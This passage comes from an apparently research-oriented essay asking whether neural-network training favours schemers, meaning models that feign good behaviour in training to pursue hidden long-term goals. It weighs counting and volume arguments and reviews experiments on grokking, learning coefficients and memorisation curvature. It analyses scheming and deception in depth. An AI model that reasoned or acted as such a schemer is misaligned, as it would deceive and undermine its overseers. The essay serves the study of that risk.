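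### Networks with no spare parameters

The calculations so far assume that the parameters a compact mechanism doesn't need stay free. This is plausible in a network much larger than its task requires. In a network with no spare capacity, training can use those parameters to reduce the loss further, so they don't stay free.

Suppose a network has 20,000 parameters and the task has 100 kinds of situation. The heuristics would use all 20,000, while the planner would use 10,050 and leave 9,950 free. If the task also rewards other abilities, training may use the free parameters to learn them. The network with the planner then constrains as many parameters as the network with the heuristics, so its volume is no larger, but its loss is lower.

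Even a small reduction in loss can make up for constraining many more parameters. In the approximation for Bayesian learners, constraining 9,950 more parameters raises the learning coefficient by 4,975. With a billion training examples, reducing the average loss by about 0.0001 is enough to offset this increase. Larger language models tend to have lower loss, which suggests that extra parameters are usually useful to them.

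Training could still favour the planner in this case because it leaves room for other useful abilities, which is the reason Carlsmith prefers. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that limiting a model's size pushes training to get as much performance as possible from the available parameters, which favours compressed mechanisms.

The capacity and volume explanations predict different effects when a network grows but its task stays the same. The pressure from limited capacity should weaken, because the network has more room for both the planner and the heuristics. The ratio between the two mechanisms' volumes should stay about the same, as long as the added parameters are free in both cases. Finding more planning in small networks than in large ones would therefore support the capacity explanation over the volume explanation.

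### The cost of computation

The case for compactness is based on the number of parameters a mechanism needs and leaves out computation, which critics argue matters more in neural networks. Programmers often accept slow code if it is short, because short code is easy to write and check. But a neural network is trained within a fixed architecture, which sets the number of layers, the calculations in each layer and the memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to perform well within those limits. Searching through plans takes computation that the network could use for more accurate heuristics.

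The computation a planner needs can grow quickly. A problem with ten moves and three options per move has 59,049 possible sequences. A network with 50 layers can't evaluate them one after another, so it would have to evaluate many in parallel. Unless the architecture shares weights between these parallel calculations, each one needs its own parameters, and the planner is no longer compact.

Supporters reply that this describes only the crudest kind of search. A planner that first finds a good halfway point can solve the problem as two five-move searches of 243 sequences each. It can also begin with an easier version of the problem. If it ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line gives a rough idea of which routes to try. People also plan shopping trips without comparing thousands of complete plans. They might look for a free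 hour and then choose a shop near where they will be.

These methods depend on the environment more than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with most journeys by road, whatever the destination, so a planner can use it for many goals. The planner can also store solutions to problems that come up often.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". The critics mean a process that evaluates many candidates before choosing one, while the supporters mean any general method that turns a goal into a plan. The critics' argument is convincing against a planner that tries everything, but weaker against an efficient one. However, each shortcut that makes a planner efficient needs its own circuit, so a planner fast enough to be useful has more parameters than the simple one that makes the case for compactness look strong. The crossover point, where one planner takes fewer parameters than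 many heuristics, therefore depends on the size of an efficient planner, which nobody knows.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect limits on running time to favour heuristics, because training can do the work in advance and store the results. They conjecture that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can perform search as they define it, though they call this speculative. A circuit needs a separate gate for every operation, much as a network without shared weights needs separate parameters. If the conjecture carries over to such networks, the mechanism with the fewest parameters would not be a planner, even when the shortest program for the task is one.

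### When each mechanism has the advantage

Variety in the task is the condition that most clearly favours planners. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a model of how training might divide its effort. They measure effort in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has P bits in total, and the environment has N kinds of situation that each require a completely different response. Producing a planner that can contribute x bits of its own in any situation costs f(x) bits. Training divides the rest among the N situations, so each situation receives

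(P − f(x))/N + x

bits altogether. The planner's contribution isn't divided by N, because it does its work after it knows which situation it is in.

Planning contributes a larger share of the bits as the environment becomes more varied. For example, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is 10x². With 20 kinds of situation, the best planner contributes one bit in each situation and direct tuning contributes about 500. With 400 kinds, the planner contributes 20 bits, enough to pick one option out of a million, and tuning contributes 15.

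Like the crossover calculation, the model assumes that heuristics for different situations have nothing in common, while one planner works for all of them. It does not involve volume. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's assumptions are questionable, and that the computation available after training limits x. They suggest that developers could make planners less likely by training many separate systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on everything.

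Even critics of the argument for search accept that networks could learn to search in tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. Heuristics do best when a modest number of patterns covers most of the data, different situations need similar intermediate results, and the network must answer in a single pass.

Humans are the usual example of planners produced by a simpler selection process. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to be careful when comparing that process, evolution, with neural-network training. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, so the brain's structure has to fit a compressed description. Gradient descent adjusts each weight directly, so a network's structure doesn't have to. Evolution may therefore have favoured compact general methods more strongly than neural-network training does.

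Gradient descent must also be able to reach the planner. Heuristics can develop one at a time, and each lowers the loss as soon as it works. In the example, the first 200 parameters can handle one kind of situation, but much of the planner's 10,000 may have to be in place before it helps at all. Hubinger and colleagues recognise that gradient descent can't reach a planner that performs well if the parameter settings around it perform badly. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* raises a similar objection to volume arguments in general, because gradient descent follows the immediate slope of the loss. Once the heuristics have lowered the loss on most situations, a half-built planner also has less left to improve.

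## Informal argument: whether an internal goal costs volume

Suppose training produces a general-purpose planner. Its goal may be the one its developers intended, or it may be a schemer with some other long-term goal. Since both kinds of planner can do equally well in training, the volume hypothesis predicts that training is more likely to produce whichever kind occupies more of weight space.

The usual argument for expecting schemers is that there are more of them than other kinds of model. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares trained models to people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther because he is determined to find out what it says and obey, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to stay out of hell. Hubinger counts essentially one Jesus and several Luthers, but a huge number of Pascals, who correspond to schemers,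 because a Pascal can care about anything.

### The image generator that draws llamas

Quintin Pope objects that the same counting would imply something absurd about image generators. A network asked for a picture of a lighthouse could draw it directly, or its early layers could draw a llama and delete it before the later layers draw the lighthouse. There are exponentially many possible llamas and only one direct method, so by this counting we should expect the network to draw a llama first.

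Generators that draw and delete a llama occupy less volume than generators that work directly, because drawing and deleting the llama takes circuits, and circuits constrain parameters. In a direct generator, the early layers can do almost anything that doesn't disturb the later ones. If the llama circuits confine each of 1,000 parameters to 1/100 of its range, they reduce the volume by a factor of 10²⁰⁰⁰. The variety of possible llamas can't make up for this, since drawing a particular llama constrains still more parameters.

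Pope applies this to schemers. A schemer has to hold a goal, infer that doing well in training would serve it, work out how to do well, and then do it. A direct model needs only the last two steps. Pope expects the circuits for the extra steps to reduce the volume by more than the number of possible goals can increase it.

### What the goal might replace

Hubinger replies that working out how to do well in training is hard, and that a goal may take fewer parameters than any other way of getting a network to do it. A model that pursues what training rewards must store a specification of it. A schemer doesn't need to store one, because it can work out what training rewards from its knowledge of the world, and almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to do so.

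Pope insists the analogy is exact because the llama causally precedes the finished picture, just as the goal precedes the good behaviour. But the picture would be the same without the llama, whereas a schemer without its goal would have no reason to behave well.

Pope had anticipated Hubinger's reply, noting that a short program can do a great deal of work when it runs, but that in a network the circuits that do the work constrain parameters too. Hubinger agrees, but says this doesn't mean that storing the result would constrain fewer parameters. Networks don't store every correct answer in their weights either, although that would avoid the computation. In the talk he says that a schemer needs more computation without being more complex, because what it works out about training exists only in its activations. That is true of its conclusions, but the circuits that reach them are in the weights.

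The size of the stored specification also depends on how accurate it has to be. Another critic doubts that training has to reach very low loss, since developers often stop it early to save computation. If a rough specification is good enough, it may constrain few parameters.

### Why the number of goals cancels

The dispute comes down to comparing how much different requirements reduce volume, which is easiest to measure in bits. Each bit halves the volume, so confining a parameter to 1/100 of its range reduces the volume by about 6.6 bits. Suppose specifying one goal takes g bits. A schemer with that particular goal then has 1/2^g of the volume it would have if its goal could be anything. But if about 2^g goals would each produce a schemer, their combined volume makes up for that reduction.

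Steven Byrnes, commenting on a critique of counting arguments, describes counting and simplicity as two ways of looking at the same thing. "The goal is" is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness", and whatever happens to follow the shorter one in memory becomes the goal. In weight space, this means that the parameters of the goal component are unconstrained. This fits Hubinger's talk, in which he says that once a model schemes, its goal makes no difference to its performance in training, so only a general penalty on the weights, if there is one, would push gradient descent to change it.

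A schemer needs L bits for the circuits that lead from its goal to good behaviour in training, and a faithful planner needs S bits for a specification that the schemer doesn't store. If the rest of the network is the same, schemers have 2^(S − L) times the volume of faithful planners. With S = 500 and L = 300, schemers have about 10⁶⁰ times the volume, and swapping the two values gives faithful planners the same advantage. For the llamas, S is zero because the llama doesn't replace anything, so the direct generator always has more volume. Pope's argument works for schemers if S is smaller than L.

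The cancellation is complete only if nearly every setting of the goal component produces a schemer. If only one in a thousand does, schemers lose another ten bits of volume. Many settings might produce no usable goal, or one that the planner can satisfy without gaining power.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), the critique Byrnes commented on, gives reasons to doubt that networks would have a separate goal component. Machinery that could serve any goal has to keep information that the current goal doesn't need, and it can't use shortcuts that work only for that goal. If a network's goal is instead spread through the circuits that produce its behaviour, changing the goal also changes the behaviour. The parameters that determine the goal are then not free to vary, so the cancellation fails.

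Belrose and Pope add that an objective stored inside a system may not govern what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many treatment plans, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that a planner with more plans to choose from would find ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room instead of operating, but would not blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery. If most objectives inside networks work like this, few settings of the goal component would produce a schemer.

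### Fifty parameters in a trillion

In Hubinger's talk, specifying the training objective takes more parameters as the objective becomes more complex, while specifying a schemer's goal takes a fixed number. Schemers therefore have the advantage once the objective is complex enough.

Carlsmith thinks most of this advantage disappears. He estimates that a trillion-parameter model needs at most about a million parameters to represent a concept such as honesty, assuming it uses no more than 1% of its parameters for at least 10,000 such concepts. But a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to appear honest, so the faithful model needs extra parameters only to use the concept as its goal, for example by storing a pointer to it.

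Pointers could differ in length. Carlsmith considers a toy picture in which the network keeps its concepts in a numbered database, with pleasure at number 15 and wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, at 125,355. The first number takes 4 bits to write and the second takes 17, so a network that pursues pleasure saves 13 bits and occupies about 8,000 times the volume of one that pursues wabi-sabi. Carlsmith doubts that this picture deserves much confidence. In any case, his estimate of 50 bits for a pointer limits the saving to about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity.

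If training favours simple goals because they free parameters for other uses, a difference of 50 parameters is negligible, since 50 more would hardly improve a model with a trillion. The effect on volume, however, doesn't depend on the size of the network. Fixing 50 bits reduces the volume by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. If each of the 50 parameters had to stay within 1/100 of its range, the factor would be 10¹⁰⁰.

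Small differences could also cancel the factor of 10¹⁵, which is about 50 bits. If a schemer's reasoning confined eight extra parameters each to 1/100 of its range, the schemer's volume would fall by a factor of 10¹⁶. Slightly worse performance would also be enough. In the approximation for Bayesian learners, with a billion training examples, an increase of about 0.000000035 in the average loss cancels 50 bits.

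Hubinger expresses the advantage that schemers have in bits, and describes the task of avoiding them as that many bits "underwater". He thinks fairly simple changes to training might overcome an advantage of 10 bits, a factor of about 1,000. An advantage of 10,000 bits, a factor of about 10³⁰¹⁰, might require a fundamentally different way of training. He doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

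We could also predict what schemers want if training strongly selected for simple goals. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training on a game about gold coins could produce a schemer that wants hydrogen. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the path training takes. If goals instead develop from whatever was useful early in training, we can't infer much about which goal a model will have from the number of possible goals.

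### How much of the reasoning is already there

L depends on how many of the schemer's circuits the task requires anyway. Hubinger expects that a capable model can already plan and knows how training works, because it has read about machine learning. Gradient descent would then only have to extend an existing goal into the distant future. The model could use its ordinary planning to work out how to pursue that goal, so L could be very small.

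Byrnes argues that few settings of the weights produce a system that can deceive people effectively, but anyone asking about very powerful AI has already assumed that training has produced a system with such abilities. The faithful planner therefore has these abilities too, and they reduce the volume of weight space it occupies as well.

This means a schemer loses no volume by having the abilities, but it must also use them throughout training. A faithful planner may need to reason about its own training only on occasional inputs, so the parameters involved have wide windows. In a schemer, the same circuits help produce the right behaviour on nearly every input, so their windows are narrower. Carlsmith also notes that working out the value of reward and deciding when to stop cooperating could take extra parameters. In *Scheming AIs*, he guesses that overall the disadvantage of schemers' extra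 reasoning outweighs the advantage of their simpler goals.

Pope doubts that training would produce hidden reasoning of this kind by accident. He expects networks to learn flexible reasoning from examples in the training data, and to use it for the purposes those examples show. His evidence is the "reversal curse", in which language models trained on "A is B" don't learn "B is A". He argues that a network that can't make that inference internally is unlikely to get from an arbitrary goal to the exact behaviour that training rewards. Pope expected later training methods to fix the curse, and used it only to illustrate how far internal reasoning lagged behind visible ability. That gap may have narrowed since he wrote in 2023.

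Hubinger concedes that schemers are slower, since they have to reason from their goal to the training task before starting it. But he expects a preference for fast mechanisms to offer little protection, because developers have good reasons to avoid such a preference. His evidence comes from language models trained to translate. As the models grew, performance on new text was worst at about the size where they could just fit the training data, and improved again beyond it. This shows that using the smallest possible network is a bad idea, but not what happens inside a larger network, where a mechanism can constrain few parameters and leave the rest free.

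### Functions or parameter settings

Belrose and Pope attack the counting argument with a parody about a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10 to the power of 430 million functions assign a sum to every pair. Training on 992 examples rules out most of these functions but barely changes the exponent, and practically all the remaining functions get most other sums wrong. Counting functions therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but it succeeded in the experiment from which Belrose and Pope take the example.

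Training can also find the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded image classifiers for doing badly on images outside the training set. The classifiers labelled the training images almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new images, even though many of the bad solutions were nearby in weight space. Belrose and Pope conclude that training doesn't pick evenly among the functions that fit the data, and that a large number of possible schemers is no reason to expect one. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

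Hubinger accepts that counting functions gives the wrong answer, but says he never meant to count them. He counts parameter settings, or programs with all their unused bits. Many different programs can compute the same function, such as a straight line.

Counting parameter settings changes the result of the addition example. A network that memorises its training data needs about 14.3 bits for each of the 992 answers, or roughly 14,200 bits in total. It can give any answers to the other problems. Specifying one particular set of those answers would take another 1.4 billion bits, which reduces the volume for that set, but the number of possible sets is larger by the same factor, so the two effects cancel, as they do for goals. A mechanism that performs addition therefore has more volume than memorisation if specifying it takes fewer than 14,200 bits, which is equivalent to confining about 2,100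 parameters to 1/100 of their range. This ignores the circuits for looking up answers, which would further reduce the memorising network's volume.

The parody therefore fails as an argument against counting parameter settings. It also differs from the case of schemers. The memorising network needs another 14.3 bits for every new training example, so more data soon favour real addition. But a schemer works out the right answer to each new example, so it needn't use any more bits as data are added.

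The same difference limits what we can learn from simple agents. Another commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope cites an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, but moving the coin in a few per cent of training episodes corrected this. Many strange goals would also have fitted the altered episodes, yet the agent learned the intended one. Byrnes answers that the agent was far too limited to scheme. A goal that didn't lead it to the coin lowered its score, whereas a capable schemer would collect the coin whatever its goal.

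People still dispute whether Hubinger's original argument was about parameter settings. His critics point to the claim that there is only one Jesus, which they say doesn't fit a count of settings because a vast number of settings produce the same function. When someone asked after the talk which space he meant, he said either weight space or function space, and described the match between them as close to one-to-one. The match isn't close enough for an argument about volume, which depends on some functions having far more settings than others.

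Belrose's more serious complaint is that nobody has counted the parameter settings, and the claim that more of them produce schemers than faithful models could be false. Belrose suggests starting from the known mathematics of very wide networks with random weights, which gives the probability of each function they might compute. Hubinger likes this approach but says it is hard to connect such low-level probabilities to a property like deception.

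### What to count evenly

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) traces the problem to a nineteenth-century puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a straight line is drawn at random between two points on the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if its two ends are random, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the circle. The answers differ because each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely. Counting possible goals has the same flaw, because the answer depends on how one lists them.

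Measuring volume avoids part of this problem, because software draws the initial weights from a known distribution. We still have to decide which weight settings count as schemers, which is hard when a network's goals are vague or vary with the situation.

In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one reader proposes counting the possible parameter settings of an enormous transformer. Of the settings that would give a superintelligent system, the reader expects only a vanishingly small fraction to give a friendly one. The essay's author finds this more reasonable than counting goals, but answers with an analogy. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs many times because it selected for them.

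Training similarly selects against goals that lead to bad behaviour during training. But legs helped the animals that had them, whereas a faithful planner may have no advantage over a schemer that behaves identically. Selection on behaviour alone can't favour the planner unless the schemer's extra reasoning makes it perform worse. Otherwise, the outcome depends on L and S, which nobody has measured, and on whether training favours mechanisms that occupy more of weight space.

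## Experiments on networks whose mechanisms are known

On simple tasks, researchers can work out which mechanism a small network uses and estimate how broad its basin is. They can then compare it with a network that fits its data using a different mechanism.

### Twenty parameters and four examples

In 2022, Hebbar trained networks with about 20 parameters on four data points and checked whether the complexity of a solution's circuit or the dimension of its solution set predicted which solution training would find. Neither seemed to predict it well, which led him to doubt the link between simple circuits and flat basins.

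The effect is limited in networks this small. In a network with one output, four examples constrain at most four of the 20 directions in weight space, so at least 16 are flat at any perfect solution. A solution that discards information might constrain three directions instead of four. If each constraint divides the volume by 100, that solution gains a factor of 100, which differences in the allowed ranges along the other directions could easily cancel.

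The prediction was less accurate for networks with more spare parameters, in which training less often found a solution with an extra flat direction. Hebbar guessed that larger networks have more of the less flat solutions, and counting conditions supports his guess. Four gradients in N dimensions are linearly dependent only if one lies in the space spanned by the other three, which usually requires N − 3 conditions to hold. Such dependence therefore becomes rarer as N grows, unless the architecture itself creates it, for example through a ReLU that is off.

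The larger networks also agreed more closely with each other on new inputs. They converged on a natural-looking function that no simple circuit could model. Training was therefore consistently biased in these trials, though apparently not toward simple circuits. Hebbar published no figures for these trials, so they are only weak evidence against the volume hypothesis.

### Memorising sums and computing them

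Modular addition allows a better comparison. A network can memorise the sums in its training data, or it can place the numbers around circles and compute with their positions. Often it memorises the training sums quickly and only much later uses the circles, which lets it get other sums right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimated the learning coefficient for single-layer networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons. Under their definition, the estimates correspond to 2λ, the effective parameter count. In networks that had learned to add modulo a prime p, the estimate grew roughly as 8p. In networks trained on a random table of answers, which they could only memorise, it grew roughly as 0.8p², the number of training examples, so each memorised answer constrained about one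 parameter.

At p = 23, these patterns give 184 effective parameters for addition and 423 for memorisation. If every window were 1/100 of its range, addition would occupy about 10⁴⁷⁸ times the volume of memorisation, because it has 239 fewer effective parameters. Below about p = 10, memorisation has fewer, because a very small table takes fewer parameters to store than to compute.

The two kinds of network learned different tasks, so the comparison is indirect. It is still informative, because a network that memorises real sums does not use their structure and should need about as many parameters as one that memorises arbitrary answers. The reliable range is narrow, however, because Panickssery and Vaintrob trusted the memorisation results mainly for tables up to size 25, and the quadratic pattern fitted less well beyond that.

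They also followed the estimate during training and reported that it tracked the loss on unseen sums, although they calculated it from training data alone. A commenter could not find the point in the plotted estimates where generalisation began, and suggested that the estimates might have risen because the training loss was falling.

### The number of frequencies

These networks use several circles, and the numbers go round each one at a different rate, called its frequency. With frequency k, the network scores a possible answer c to a + b by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is right. For p = 53 and a frequency of 1, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.993. Averaging the scores from frequencies 1 and 7 lowers the highest wrong score to 0.83. The Kempner Institute's *Where Do Features Come From?* describes this as destructive interference between the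 wrong answers' waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a majority vote.

If each frequency is a feature with its own constraints, a network that uses fewer frequencies should have a broader basin. At p = 53, Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks learned between four and seven circles. If the effective parameter count were proportional to the number of circles, the largest count would be 75% higher than the smallest, but all the estimates were within about 10% of each other.

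They explain this by proposing that the circles can substitute for one another, like the two weights in the loss a²b². If a few circles are enough to give the right answer, each sufficient group of circles has its own set of near-solutions, and a network with many circles lies where these sets cross. The learning coefficient there is the same as on any one of the sets. They calculate that the coefficient is at least 4p for a single circle, and suggest that the measured 8p may mean the networks need at least two circles.

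Some of the extra circles may be necessary. McCracken and colleagues predict and confirm in experiments that networks with trainable embeddings or several hidden layers need a number of features that grows with the logarithm of the modulus n. Panickssery and Vaintrob themselves expect the number of circles to matter when a strong penalty on large weights keeps each circuit small.

The simplest version of "fewer features, broader basin" fails here if a feature is something a person can recognise in the network. The version based on effective parameters is still consistent with the result, because a spare circuit adds few constraints. But the agreement is only within 10%, and 10% of 8p is about 42 parameters at p = 53. With windows of 1/100, that many constraints change the volume by a factor of 10⁸⁴. The experiment therefore rules out an effective parameter count proportional to the number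 of circles, but the number of circles could still have a large effect on volume.

### One network before and after the switch

Following a single network through grokking avoids having to compare different tasks. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each of which squares its input. The networks learned addition modulo 53, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

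The networks soon fitted the training sums almost perfectly but did badly on the rest. The estimated learning coefficient then rose to a peak and declined, while accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply and accuracy on the training sums hardly changed. The general solution therefore appears broader than the earlier memorising one, in the same network and on the same data.

For this network, the formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive give the reverse of the measured order. λ is at most 27,136 for memorisation and 80,896 for a typical general solution. The order is reversed because the memorisation formula holds the weights into the hidden layer fixed and counts only the weights out of it. The figure for the general solution corresponds to 161,792 constrained directions among 162,816 weights, which leaves only the usual rescaling of each unit free. Cullen and colleagues note that λ would be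 lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct units.

They found that the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width learned to add. They conclude that a wide network isn't just a narrow one with redundant units attached. If so, training didn't find the compact copy of a small network that the proven lower bounds rely on, and the trained networks lacked the free parameters that give such a copy its volume.

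Growth with width doesn't prove this, however, because idle units also raise λ. In this architecture, each unit has 106 incoming and 53 outgoing weights. A fully used unit adds 79 to λ, and an idle one adds up to 26.5. Adding units of either kind would make the estimate grow roughly in proportion to width. The slope could distinguish the two cases, but Cullen and colleagues treat the absolute values of their estimates as reliable only up to an unknown scale. Panickssery and Vaintrob found much weaker growth. Their largest network had more than three times as many parameters as their smallest, but its estimate was only slightly higher.

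Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. During the switch, the trace and the learning coefficient peaked and fell together. Once the networks had learned to add, the learning coefficient kept falling until it leveled off, but the trace began to rise. The researchers suggest that continued training left the network with fewer constrained directions and made the remaining ones sharper. The first change enlarges the basin and the second shrinks it, so a falling learning coefficient alone doesn't show that the basin kept growing at the tolerance that matters.

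### Weight norm as another explanation

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the same switch by weight decay, without referring to volume. Weight decay penalises the norm of the weights, which is their length as a vector. A network lowers its loss by giving the right answer a higher score, which usually takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with a small norm. Weight decay gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other, even if the network learned the less efficient one first.

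A mechanism with a smaller weight norm can still occupy less volume. Suppose one mechanism needs 20 weights near 1, and another needs 40 weights near 0.5. The second has half the squared norm, so weight decay favours it. But if each weight must fall within a window of width 1/100, the second mechanism's 20 extra constraints divide its volume by 10⁴⁰. A normal starting distribution with a standard deviation of 1 is denser near the smaller weights, but this raises the second mechanism's relative volume by a factor of only about 150.

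Varma and colleagues tested their explanation on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels could only memorise, and they needed a larger norm to reach a given score as the number of examples grew. For networks that computed the sums, the norm didn't depend on the number of examples. Memorisation should therefore be more efficient than computation only below some critical amount of data.

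This led to a surprising prediction, which they confirmed. They trained networks on all the sums and then continued training on a small subset. Nothing in the subset contradicted what the networks had learned, but when the subset was small enough, the networks' accuracy on the other sums collapsed to nearly zero. The collapse came at a sharp threshold in subset size that didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. They also trained 200 new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, slightly more than their estimate of the critical amount. At least six of these networks settled at intermediate accuracy, as they would if the two mechanisms were nearly equally efficient.

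The volume hypothesis also predicts a critical amount of data, because each memorised example adds constraints, while the addition mechanism needs the same number however many examples there are. If Panickssery and Vaintrob's figures carried over to these transformers, the two mechanisms would constrain the same number of parameters at about 900 examples (8 × 113). That is not far from the critical amount Varma and colleagues estimated, although the architectures differ. The existence of a threshold is therefore not evidence for the norm explanation over the volume explanation, or the reverse.

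Grokking without weight decay is more informative. It occurs, but it is slower and often harder to produce, and Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent has some other bias in the same direction as weight decay. That bias could come from volume, or from a tendency of gradient descent itself to find solutions of small norm.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also determine which of the two mechanisms a network learns. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) trained networks on 20% of the sums modulo 127 with the Adam optimiser. The networks found the general solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but at 0.005 they found one that didn't generalise. Tian attributes this to small steps staying within the region that leads to the general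 solution, while large steps escape to a memorising solution that scores higher on the quantity that training increases in the hidden units. The volume of each basin under the starting distribution is the same at all three learning rates, so volume alone can't explain the change.

### Why stored items look flat on average

Researchers seldom know the full mechanism in larger models, but they can find text that a model reproduces word for word. Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, because a small change to the weights is enough to stop the model from reproducing it. This seems to support the idea that general mechanisms have broader basins.

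Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that the relationship reverses when the loss is averaged over many examples. (Goodfire is a company that studies how AI models work internally.) Suppose there are 10,000 training inputs. One direction in weight space belongs to a shared mechanism and has a curvature of 1 on every input. Another direction stores a single item and has a curvature of 100 on that item and zero on all the others. The average curvatures are 1 and 0.01. The second direction is therefore ten times narrower than the first on the stored item, but ten times wider on the average loss.

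*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Goodfire's account, tested this on trained models. Its method splits a weight matrix into components, each reading one direction of the incoming activations and writing one direction of output. It approximates a component's curvature by multiplying the mean square of the activations the component reads by the mean square of the loss gradient where it writes. In one layer of the language model OLMo-2 7B, the flattest half of the components responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

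They then deleted the flatter components from parts of three layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature. The share of memorised passages that the model reproduced exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of historical quotations, which they hadn't used to tune the method, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

An image classifier gave similar results. Merullo and colleagues trained it with random labels on a tenth of its images, so it could fit those labels only by memorising them. Deleting flat components reduced the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. It then gave the true label for 66.5% of these images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 71.7%. The general mechanism was apparently already present before the deletion, but the memorised labels overrode it on particular images.

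These results complicate the claim that general mechanisms have broader basins, because stored items gain volume in the same way as rarely active heuristics. But Merullo and colleagues ranked directions within a model rather than comparing the volumes of whole mechanisms, so a general mechanism could still have the larger volume if it constrains few enough directions.

Flat components can still affect the loss. Deleting them raised the language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 19.0 to 22.8, which corresponds to an increase of about 0.18 in the average loss. Many directions that each matter to only a few inputs can together have a large effect on the loss, so a volume estimate that assumed the weights could move freely along all of them would be far too high.

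### Arithmetic in language models

Merullo and colleagues also measured which abilities the language model lost when they removed its flat components. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that the model kept.

| Type of task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
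| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit's effect on factual recall depended on how common the fact was. The model's accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, but its accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before and correctly set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260.

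Arithmetic's place near the bottom is unexpected, since one short algorithm works for every sum. One explanation is that language models don't use such an algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that these models rely on "a bag of heuristics". Goodfire likewise points to earlier work that found features for adding numbers in specific ranges. Such a heuristic is active on very few inputs, so the loss, averaged over all inputs, would look flat with respect to its parameters.

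Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models add using a more systematic mechanism. Merullo and colleagues say their results don't rule this out, because the flat components could contain precise, sophisticated structure instead of narrow patterns. They measured curvature on a broad sample of text, most of which involves no arithmetic, so an exact algorithm for addition would look flat too, even if it were active on every sum.

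Measuring curvature on arithmetic problems alone would better distinguish a shared algorithm from a set of heuristics. A shared algorithm should then have high curvature, since every problem depends on it, while each heuristic should still have fairly low curvature. If language models use heuristics, that would be only limited evidence against a general bias towards compact mechanisms, because arithmetic is a small part of their training data. The weights behind even a large set of arithmetic heuristics could therefore vary widely without raising the overall loss much, so using heuristics would reduce the volume only slightly.

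## Measured volumes, and whether training follows them

Researchers have begun to roughly estimate volumes for trained networks with millions of parameters. They have tested whether gradient descent reaches solutions in proportion to their volume, but only on small networks and easy tasks.

### Measuring volume by distance

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume around a trained network by measuring how far its weights can move. They pick a random direction in weight space and move the weights along it until the network's predictions differ from the originals by more than a cutoff. The cutoff is usually 0.01 nats of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They repeat this for 100 to 3,000 directions.

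If a region in n dimensions extends a distance r in every direction, its volume is rⁿ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. If r varies with direction, rⁿ is replaced by its average over all directions. Weighting the volume by the starting distribution means replacing rⁿ with the starting probability added up along the line in each direction.

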